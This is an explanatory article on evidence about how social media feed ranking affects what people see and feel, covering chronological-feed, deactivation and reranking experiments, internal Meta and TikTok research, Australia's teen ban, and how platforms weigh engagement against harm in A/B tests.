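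A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed:

| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. None of these categories is harmful in itself, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure violence, abuse or falsehood. But a feed that replaces posts from news outlets with posts from activists could leave people less informed, even if every post follows the platform's rules.

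Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. This group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the weaker result. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

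Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, especially conservative activists, and that people keep following those accounts after the ranked feed is turned off. At the end of the study, the team checked participants' chronological feeds, including those of people assigned to the ranked feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to political posts. The result held after the team adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

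If the explanation is right, a chronological feed doesn't show what people would see if their feeds had never been ranked. Milli and colleagues raise the same concern about their own comparison, which would then understate how much Twitter's ranking had increased hostility. On Facebook too, some of the untrustworthy sources in people's chronological feeds in 2020 may have been ones they had found through ranked feeds in earlier years.

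Experiments on individual users also can't capture changes in what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and publishers have a reason to write more of them, and these posts will appear in both ranked and unranked feeds.

### Why the answer depends on the type of harm

In 2020, Facebook's ranking promoted posts that it expected to draw reactions and demoted some that it considered harmful, while a chronological feed did neither. Many uncivil posts draw comments without breaking a rule, so they probably gained more from promotion than they lost through demotion, and they became rarer in the chronological feed. Content from untrustworthy sources, which Facebook targeted for demotion, especially after the election, became more common.

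Chronological feeds also favor accounts that post often. An account that posts 50 times a day fills a chronological feed, whereas a ranked feed can show only its most promising posts. *What can we learn from the first studies*, a Tech Policy Press article, notes that a chronological feed has no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". Sources of poor-quality news may therefore benefit from a chronological feed if they post more often than a user's friends do.

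This explanation fits the results, but the experiment can't confirm it because the chronological feed changed every part of the ranking at once. Meta could test it by giving one random group a feed with demotions but no engagement predictions, and another a feed with predictions but no demotions. If the explanation is right, the first group would see fewer uncivil posts than users with the normal feed, and the second would see more posts from untrustworthy sources.

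Other changes to Facebook's feed in 2020 show that a platform can reduce one harm without increasing another. In one test, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics, and users spent only about 5% less time on Facebook. However, political news also fell by more than half, and participants knew less about current events. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This reduced uncivil language and, Iyer reports, misinformation.

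The averages may also hide large differences between users. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) used data on all active American adults and found that most saw little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, while exposure was highly concentrated. A 69% average increase could therefore mean hardly any change for most people and much more misinformation for a few. An experiment in the same research cut exposure to these sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on attitudes.

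All these experiments involved adults, and they mostly measured political content. They provide little evidence about self-harm videos, sexual content or the hundreds of dieting videos a teenager might see. The closest evidence on such material is the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, in which TikTok showed many more mental health videos to accounts that lingered on them. But the researchers had programmed the accounts to linger, so the audit can't show whether real teenagers watch harmful videos longer than they want to.

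## Does what a feed shows change how people feel?

Most experiments on ranking have recorded what people saw and what they thought about politics, not how they felt. Researchers who study wellbeing usually examine whether using a platform affects people, or whether the effect grows with the time they spend on it. To test recommendation policy, researchers have to instead compare people who use the same platform but see different posts.

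Changing what a feed shows can have a different effect on how people feel than quitting the platform. Someone who quits Facebook also gives up its private messages, notifications and late nights, so feeling better afterwards doesn't show that the feed's ranking was at fault. Quitting could also leave people feeling no different on average because the effects of cheering and upsetting posts cancel out. In that case, a better ranking would help people even though quitting doesn't.

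### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of these users to deactivate and checked that they did. The payment was $102, according to MindBlog's *Effects of social media on well-being* (2020).

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, run in partnership with Meta before the 2020 election, that also covered Instagram. It compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The payments and sample sizes for 2020 come from Influencer Marketing Hub's *Quit Instagram, Get Paid and Feel Better*.

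| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Some of the 2,743 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time off | 4 weeks | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Payment | $102 | $150, compared with $25 | $150, compared with $25 |
| Outcome | Index of subjective wellbeing | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety |
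| Improvement, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Influencer Marketing Hub misreads the unit by calling this roughly a 6% rise in happiness.

Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the effect of a break at 15% of an average psychological intervention's for Facebook and 22% for Instagram. These figures appear to be swapped, because the Facebook effect was larger. They imply that an average intervention improves scores by about 0.27 standard deviations. A fifth of that is worthwhile across millions of people, but few of them would notice it.

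The 2020 comparison could understate the benefit of leaving, because the control group also left for a week and may still have felt better for it. It could also overstate the benefit, because the six-week group received $125 more, and the money may have made them feel better.

The result also depends on what people do instead. In 2018, those who left Facebook spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time socialising with friends and family and watching television alone. People who replaced an hour of scrolling with an hour on another app might not see the same improvement. Those who left Facebook also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the experiment ended, they still used Facebook much less than before.

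### Time spent

These experiments cut use of one platform to zero, so they can't show the effect of halving it. Someone who keeps scrolling on impulse after losing interest, like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, would gain more by stopping earlier than by leaving the platform.

Research on hours of use is mostly correlational. Heavier users report more depression and anxiety and worse sleep, but depression may lead teenagers to scroll more, and those who can't sleep have more time to scroll. Self-reported hours are also inaccurate. Smithsonian magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (2026) says that in studies that tracked phones directly, adolescents used them for five hours a day, two hours more than they reported. Random errors make a real link between time and mood look weaker than it is, but if unhappy teenagers are more likely to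 overestimate their use, the errors could make a link appear where none exists.

### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study. A court filing by US school districts suing the company describes a project, code-named Mercury, that began in 2019. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that its aims included learning how Meta's apps affected polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interactions. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the internal finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

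According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work, did not publish the results, and told staff that the results were tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed, writing that "the Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

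The criticism of the method based on the media narrative is reasonable, because participants know they have deactivated Facebook. Those who have read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and that expectation alone may lead them to feel better or say they do. A week is also short enough that the novelty of a break could affect the results.

But this criticism applies to every deactivation experiment, including the 2020 study in which Meta took part, and it shows only that the effect might be smaller than it looked. Meta could have tested this by asking participants beforehand how they expected to feel. If only those who expected to feel better ended up feeling better, expectations would be the more likely explanation. Meta could also have paid a second group to give up another app with a bad reputation.

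The quoted finding gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It agrees with the published experiments, and like them it concerns leaving Facebook, so Meta could not have used it to decide which posts to demote.

### What an average can hide

Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, gave its post on the 2020 study the title *Is this a lot or a little?* The answer depends on how the effect is spread. Each row of this invented example gives an average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations:

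| Who changes when they leave | Change for each of them |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.06 |
| 6% of people | +1.0 |
| 20% of people, and another 10% | +0.5 for the first group, −0.4 for the second |

In the first case, nobody has much reason to care. In the second, the platform seriously harms one user in seventeen and does no harm to the rest. In the third, leaving would be good for some people and bad for others. An experiment that reports only the average can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same person both leaving and staying over the same six weeks.

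Researchers can look for groups that respond more strongly. In the 2020 study, people over 35 accounted for most of the Facebook effect and women under 25 for most of the Instagram effect. If those young women were a fifth of the Instagram sample and nobody else changed, their improvement would have been about 0.2 standard deviations, five times the average. Allcott and colleagues call the subgroup analysis exploratory. Someone who compares enough groups will find one that stands out by chance, so another experiment is needed to confirm the result.

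Small effects also require very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study that compares two equal groups needs approximately:

People in each group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400 people in each group. A change to the ranking would probably affect people less than leaving the platform altogether. If its effect were 0.02, the study would need to survey 40,000 people in each group about how they felt. Platforms can run surveys of that size, but few outside researchers can. An experiment with 500 people that finds no effect on wellbeing has therefore ruled out only fairly large effects.

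### When friends stay behind

A person who quits a platform while others stay may miss the jokes, plans and gossip shared there. The statistician Tobias Dahl and colleagues call this the cost of missing out and argue that existing studies don't capture it. According to Smithsonian magazine, they think it could hide social media's true effect on teenagers.

Suppose a platform lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations compared with a world without it. A teenager who quits alone escapes that harm but loses 0.15 by being left out. An experiment on individuals would find that quitting improves wellbeing by 0.05, although it would improve by 0.20 if everyone quit. Such an experiment can also overstate the benefit of everyone quitting. If teenagers use the platform mainly to arrange to meet, a few people who leave can still hear about plans from friends who stayed, but if everyone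 leaves there may be fewer plans.

Australia's social media ban could in principle show what happens when friends leave social media together. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat have been legally required to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation's first report, compared answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before or around the start of the ban with those they gave in March and April 2026.

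| | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought that children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing did not change measurably. This is very weak evidence on whether social media harms children, because most of them were still using it. The share of children with an account fell by about 10 percentage points, and half of those who kept one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average across all the children would rise by only 0.02. By a rough calculation, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each child's two answers, the survey could not have distinguished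 a change smaller than about 0.08 from chance at the evaluators' strict threshold.

The evaluation also has no comparison group of children outside the ban. Children did more homework at the second survey, for example, but the first took place near the end of the school year and in the early summer holidays. That difference in timing could also explain a change in mood. Fewer children thought others were missing out, as one would expect from Dahl's argument, but the eSafety Commissioner warns that this may reflect public discussion of the ban more than any account closures by platforms.

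In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be similar in most ways except that the law covers only the younger one. They found no clear difference in social media use at the age limit, but they had planned the sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

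Even with better enforcement, the benefit of friends leaving together would be hard to measure with this method. The ban also affects a 16-year-old whose 15-year-old friends have lost their accounts, so the difference between the two ages would understate its full effect. Barnes and colleagues plan another survey for December 2026. Luke Wolfenden, a member of the team, said in the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) that effects on wellbeing in particular take time to emerge.

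### Reordering the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effects of a feed's content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feeds as they loaded. Participants agreed to this, unlike the users in Facebook's 2014 "emotional contagion" experiment.

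An AI model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Before the team changed the feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The study lasted ten days in July and August 2024. The team did not change the feeds for the first three days, then used the extension to rerank them for the next seven. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a second experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments had control groups whose feeds stayed in X's order.

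Short surveys, made to look like posts, appeared in the feed and asked people how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Another survey followed the day after the experiment ended.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth towards the other party while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
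| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |

All these differences from the control groups were statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the two changes in the last row are equal in size to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between the parties in the United States. Feelings of calm and excitement did not change significantly in either experiment.

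This is good evidence that the choice of posts affects how people feel while they read them. Participants stayed on X, and the team found no significant change in the time they spent there, so leaving X or using it less can't explain the result. Participants' expectations are also less likely to explain it than in a deactivation study, because 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience and others guessed at changes the team had not made.

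Oddly, though, adding a few hostile posts changed anger as much as removing nearly all of them. Where the surveys appeared may explain this. In the first experiment, which removed hostile posts, the control group got the survey after a hostile post, and the other group got it where that post would have been. In the second, which added them, the survey came directly after an added hostile post, while the control group got its survey without one. Both experiments therefore partly measured the effect of having just read one hostile post, which would be similar however many others the person had seen that day.

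The effect on emotions may also be brief. In the final survey, participants rated how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week, and neither experiment significantly affected their answers. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived, but a five-point scale and a week's memory may instead have been too crude to detect a difference of a few points in anger. Neither survey measured life satisfaction or symptoms of depression, so the results don't show whether months of a calmer feed would improve either.

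The sample also limits how widely the result applies. The team excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, recruited only people with a party preference, and ran the study during an election campaign. A feed with little political content would have few hostile posts to remove.

### Body image on Instagram

Instagram has also studied one of the harms that worry most parents. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document about posts that prominently showed people's chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or related to disordered eating or negative body image. The posts, which Meta's researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", did not break Instagram's rules.

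During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then labelled by hand a sample of what those teenagers saw over three months. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

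The average for all the teenagers would be about 4.7%, which describes neither group well. Adult themes, risky behaviour, and violence and suffering together made up 27% of what the same 223 teenagers saw, almost twice the share for the others, according to cnyes, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the Reuters report.

Such posts could be making teenagers feel worse, but the figures also fit other explanations. Teenagers who already dislike their bodies may search for dieting advice or pause longer on pictures of thin people, and the feed then shows them more. Another factor, such as an eating disorder or teasing at school, may affect both how they feel and what they watch. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers stressed they had not proved that Instagram caused the feelings.

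Jamie and colleagues' audit of TikTok shows that viewing habits alone can produce such a gap. The accounts that lingered on mental health videos were run by software, which has no feelings, and they were still shown more of those videos.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A girl who feels bad about her body may linger on a dieting video, be shown more of them, feel worse, and linger on the next one. A survey and a count of posts can't show how much each step contributes. Instagram could find out by randomly choosing half of the teenagers who see a lot of this material, ranking it lower in their feeds for several months, and then asking both halves how they feel about their bodies.

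By the earlier formula, an experiment that split the study's 223 most affected teenagers into two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,600 teenagers in each group, and Instagram almost certainly has that many. Instagram also has a reason to demote these posts without waiting for proof, because its own advisers had recommended limiting them and a teenager loses little by seeing fewer.

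### The argument over teenagers

The public dispute about adolescent mental health is mostly about whether and how long teenagers use social media, not how feeds rank posts. In *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for an epidemic of mental illness among the young. Supporters can point to the link between heavy use and depression, the harms teenagers report in surveys, and the deactivation experiments. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes findings from August 2026 that the age at which children start using social media, along with parents and schools, may matter as much as restricting access.

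Sceptics reply that the link is weak and gets weaker in better studies. Smithsonian magazine reports that, among studies following tens of thousands of teenagers for several years, some find no effect and others find small effects in either direction. In 2024, the US National Academies documented serious harm to individual teenagers, as well as benefits, but judged the evidence insufficient to say that social media was causing ill health across the adolescent population. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media* said that an Australian study's results did not support its argument for delaying access.

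Teenagers also differ in what they get from these platforms. Bethany Teachman, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, points to research showing that some, particularly LGBTQ+ teenagers, rely on online spaces for support. A ban that helps their classmates might harm them.

The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a large average effect on teenagers. But weak correlations and experiments on individuals can't rule one out if much of the harm comes from social life having moved online for everyone. The deactivation experiments don't settle the question, because their participants were adults or nearly adults and most of their friends stayed on the platform. Whatever the average effect, few people dispute that some children come to harm, and a platform can act on the posts those children see.

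Asking teenagers what caused their feelings doesn't establish the cause, because they don't know how they would have felt without Instagram. After the press reported on its internal research, Facebook replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that teenage boys with problems such as loneliness or anxiety said more often that Instagram made these better than that it made them worse. Yet in a note on one of its presentations about teenagers, Facebook said that the method was not suited to evaluating causal claims about social media and wellbeing. That limitation applies to reassuring answers as much as to alarming ones.

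A study now under way should at least reduce errors from memory. Ella Moeck, a psychologist at Adelaide University, is asking Australians aged 18 to 25 how they feel six times a day for two weeks, while Meta supplies records of when they posted, commented and liked. The original plan included under-16s, but the ban made that impossible. By matching the answers to Meta's records, Moeck can see whether a bad mood tends to come before or after a particular kind of activity. Researchers would still have to change the feed at random to separate the effect of the posts from everything else in a person's day.

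## How does a platform decide whether to adopt a ranking change?

Suppose an integrity team wants to demote hostile arguments, such as the parking quarrel, by halving the score of any post that its software predicts will turn nasty. Before the change reaches every user, the team has to show how it affects the feed and people's use of the app. The company can measure use far more precisely than most harms, and this affects which changes it adopts.

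### From idea to launch

The team first tests the demotion offline by using it to reorder stored feeds. It can count how many hostile posts users would no longer see, and check whether the software has mistaken teasing between friends for a fight. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), executives said that AI agents now help engineers evaluate content and test ranking changes. Stored data can't show how users would have reacted to posts they never saw, so the team then runs an A/B test.

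*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experimenters from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. If a platform tested 10,000 changes that had no effect, about 500 would still appear to affect any given measure at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

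During the test, a dashboard shows how the two groups differ. For the invented demotion, it might look like this:

| Measure | Purpose | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of hostile posts | Goal | −10% | −11% to −9% |
| Sessions (times users open the app) | Guardrail: must not fall by more than 0.05% | −0.10% | −0.14% to −0.06% |
| User reports | Guardrail: must not rise by more than 1% | −1% | −4% to +2% |

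The team takes these results to a launch review, where managers decide whether to adopt the change. Sigerson and colleagues found that managers weigh the measured effects alongside drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't capture. At Facebook, these apparently included politics. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported that the policy team allowed a demotion of "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments, only in groups. They reported that the team exempted pages because the demotion there would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, disputed this. He said that the demotion could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that saboteurs could get a page demoted by flooding it with abusive comments.

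If the managers approve the change, the company may keep a small holdout, a group of users who don't get it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that teams often have goals for 6 to 12 months, which the company measures against such a group. The company may aim for more daily users, more revenue or lower prevalence of harmful content. A launch test, however, measures clicks and views over a week or two, and the value model adds up predicted actions. A platform can therefore "maximise engagement" in its ranking formula but not in its company goals, or the reverse.

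### How many sessions is less harm worth?

The invented demotion reduces views of hostile posts by 10% but costs 0.10% of sessions. Suppose that a milder version reduces them by 4% and costs no sessions. The choice depends on how many sessions the platform would give up for each 1% reduction:

| Rule | Strong version | Mild version | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1% reduction is worth 0.02% of sessions | 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 | 0.08 − 0 = +0.08 | Strong |
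| Each 1% reduction is worth 0.005% of sessions | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 | 0.02 − 0 = +0.02 | Mild |
| Sessions must not fall by more than 0.05% | Fails | Passes | Mild |

A platform can set this exchange rate openly by combining its measures into a single score, which experimenters call an overall evaluation criterion. A guardrail also sets a rate, but less visibly. Under the rule in the last row, a demotion that removed every hostile post would fail if it reduced sessions by 0.06%, so no reduction in harm can justify a loss beyond the limit. If a company has neither a combined score nor a firm limit, its managers still set a rate each time they approve or reject a change, though they may never write it down and may apply a different one the next week.

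### Why rare harms are hard to see

Hostile arguments are common enough to count, but most violating content is much rarer. Suppose a harm makes up 0.05% of views and a change reduces it by 5%, to 0.0475%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the platform needs approximately:

Labelled views in each group = 16 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ (change in rate)²

= 16 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 12.8 million

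At 30 seconds a label, labelling the two groups' views would occupy more than 100 people for a year. It would probably take even more people, because views by the same user resemble one another. Sampling risky posts more heavily, as Pinterest does, reduces the work, and AI labellers lower its cost. Even so, a platform that runs thousands of tests a year could hardly do this for each one.

With a million labelled views in each group, reviewers would expect about 500 violations in each, and chance could easily produce a difference of 60, or 12%. A change that increased violations by 5% would usually pass a guardrail that blocks only statistically significant increases. Small increases also compound, so twenty launches that each raise a harm by 1% together raise it by 22%, even if no single test detects an increase. A holdout group that receives none of the twenty changes is more likely to reveal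 the total increase.

The company could instead require teams to show that a harm has not risen by more than 5%. With a million labels per group, most harmless changes would fail that test too. So the wording of the guardrail determines whether a team can launch a change when the results are inconclusive.

Because labels are expensive, platforms rely on classifier scores, user reports and surveys. A classifier can score every view at little cost, but most of the views it flags may be harmless. Suppose 0.05% of views are violations, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless views. It then flags 0.24% of all views, five-sixths of them wrongly. A 5% fall in violations would reduce the flagged share by less than 1%, and a small rise in views of boxing videos that the classifier mistakes for assaults could hide the improvement. Scores are especially misleading if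 the same classifier also chooses which posts to demote. Violations it recognises get fewer views, but violations it misses may take their place, and the scores would show only the decrease.

The number of user reports depends on who sees a post and how easy it is to report. A platform would get fewer reports if it showed hateful posts mainly to people who agreed with them, or if it moved the report button to a second menu. Cunningham and colleagues also note that some users report posts to hurt rivals or promote a cause.

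Surveys can detect experiences that classifiers miss, and they need far fewer observations when an experience is common. In Instagram's 2021 survey, 11.9% of users reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Detecting a 5% relative fall in that share would take about 47,000 respondents in each group. But survey results depend on who replies and which questions they are asked. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, users who received Instagram's recent changes were no less likely to report bullying than a holdout group that had not received them, but those who reported it described it as less severe. If users had been asked only whether they had been bullied, the survey would have missed the difference in severity.

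Tests of broad outcomes rarely produce a clear answer. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes usually move measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had it and those who had been kept off it for six months. A guardrail on general wellbeing would therefore almost never stop a launch, even if the change badly affected a small group. The workshop's participants had more success with narrow aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

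### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In 2020, Facebook had to choose between a strong and a mild demotion much like the ones in the example. Roose and colleagues report that the company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and used it to demote those posts.

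The demotion reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

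Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell, so outsiders can't calculate how Facebook weighed sessions against reductions in harm. A loss of 0.01% would suggest that Facebook placed very little value on the extra reduction in harm, while a loss of 2% would have been serious for any business. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. His reply is compatible with the summary, because a measure can decide the outcome when the other results are good, even if it isn't the only consideration.

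In a lawsuit against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) alleges that the company's researchers tested changes to young Instagram users' recommendations that produced "a meaningful drop in exposure" to harmful posts. Meta allegedly did not adopt the changes because of a "clear engagement cost". The complaint does not give the size of either effect.

### Hiding like counts on Instagram

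Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019, under the name Project Daisy. One version hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own, and another left them visible on certain accounts with many followers. Massachusetts says that both versions reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing how others are doing), and that the one that hid more counts reduced it more. Meta's researchers recommended the change in October 2020.

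Instagram decided in May 2021 to leave like counts visible by default and let users hide them. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that hiding the counts had less effect than the company expected on how people felt and how much they used Instagram, and that some people really liked the change and others really didn't. BNN Bloomberg reported that some users became more active because they felt less pressure, while others became less active because they found it harder to see what was popular.

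Massachusetts calls this explanation false. Its complaint quotes internal documents that described Daisy as one of the clearest ways to improve wellbeing on Instagram and warned of "non-trivial revenue impacts". Both sides can cite the same research partly because the results were mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general measures of wellbeing. Meta's researchers considered less social comparison an improvement in wellbeing in itself, so they saw the test as a success, but someone who wanted people to feel better overall could reasonably call it a disappointment.

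The default mattered more than having the option to hide like counts. According to an internal document from August 2021, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they were visible by default, while 35% kept them hidden when they were hidden by default. If the 2% benefit applied equally to everyone whose counts were hidden, social comparison across all users would fall by 0.7% with counts hidden by default and by about 0.01% with counts visible by default, which is the setting Instagram chose. People who seek out the setting may benefit more than average, but they would have to benefit nearly fifty times as much for the two defaults to have the same effect.

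A settlement announced in August 2026 requires Meta to disable like counts on teenagers' own posts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Instagram tested a different version, which hid other people's counts. Under the settlement, a teenager may still see how many likes an adult influencer gets.

### TikTok's screen-time prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors. A prompt appears when the time is up, but they can bypass the limit. This isn't a ranking change, but Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok describes in unusual detail how the company judged it. The state had blacked out the relevant passages improperly, so reporters could still copy the text.

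Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4% in a test, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. None of TikTok's three measures of success was a reduction in screen time. One was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and an executive approved the prompt on condition that it had little effect on TikTok's "core metrics".

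The 10% limit was a guardrail, and it shows how little change TikTok was prepared to accept. A 10% fall would have left average use at about 98 minutes, while reaching the advertised 60 would have taken a fall of 45%. The averages don't show how many teenagers stopped at an hour, and revisiting the design would not necessarily have meant withdrawing it. But a company that wanted the prompt to work would presumably have revisited the design after a fall of only 1.4%, and Kentucky says TikTok did not.

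*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote about TikTok's time limit, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". Another employee said the aim was to help increase daily users and retention. TikTok's spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He added that the company had introduced the limit voluntarily. Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder may have been no more effective. Massachusetts alleges that users dismissed it 40 times as often as they followed it.

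### When short tests give the wrong answer

Sigerson and colleagues say that on social media a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up along a smooth curve, tests of different lengths would capture these shares of it:

| Length of test | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% |
| 2 weeks | 28% |
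| 1 month | 50% |
| 3 months | 88% |

A company can allow for this by multiplying a two-week result by about 3.6, as long as the effect keeps moving in the same direction. It usually does, and researchers at Netflix found in 200 tests that a decision after two weeks would have matched one after two months 95% of the time. But the workshop's participants named changes to the quality or relevance of content as one of the main exceptions, and many integrity changes are of this kind.

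| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications | Use fell | Use was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was higher after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a random group's ranking | Views were up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

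The quality measures that mattered most in the last row were those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. The group without these protections had a worse feed for two years, and courts have begun to limit tests that suspend safety features.

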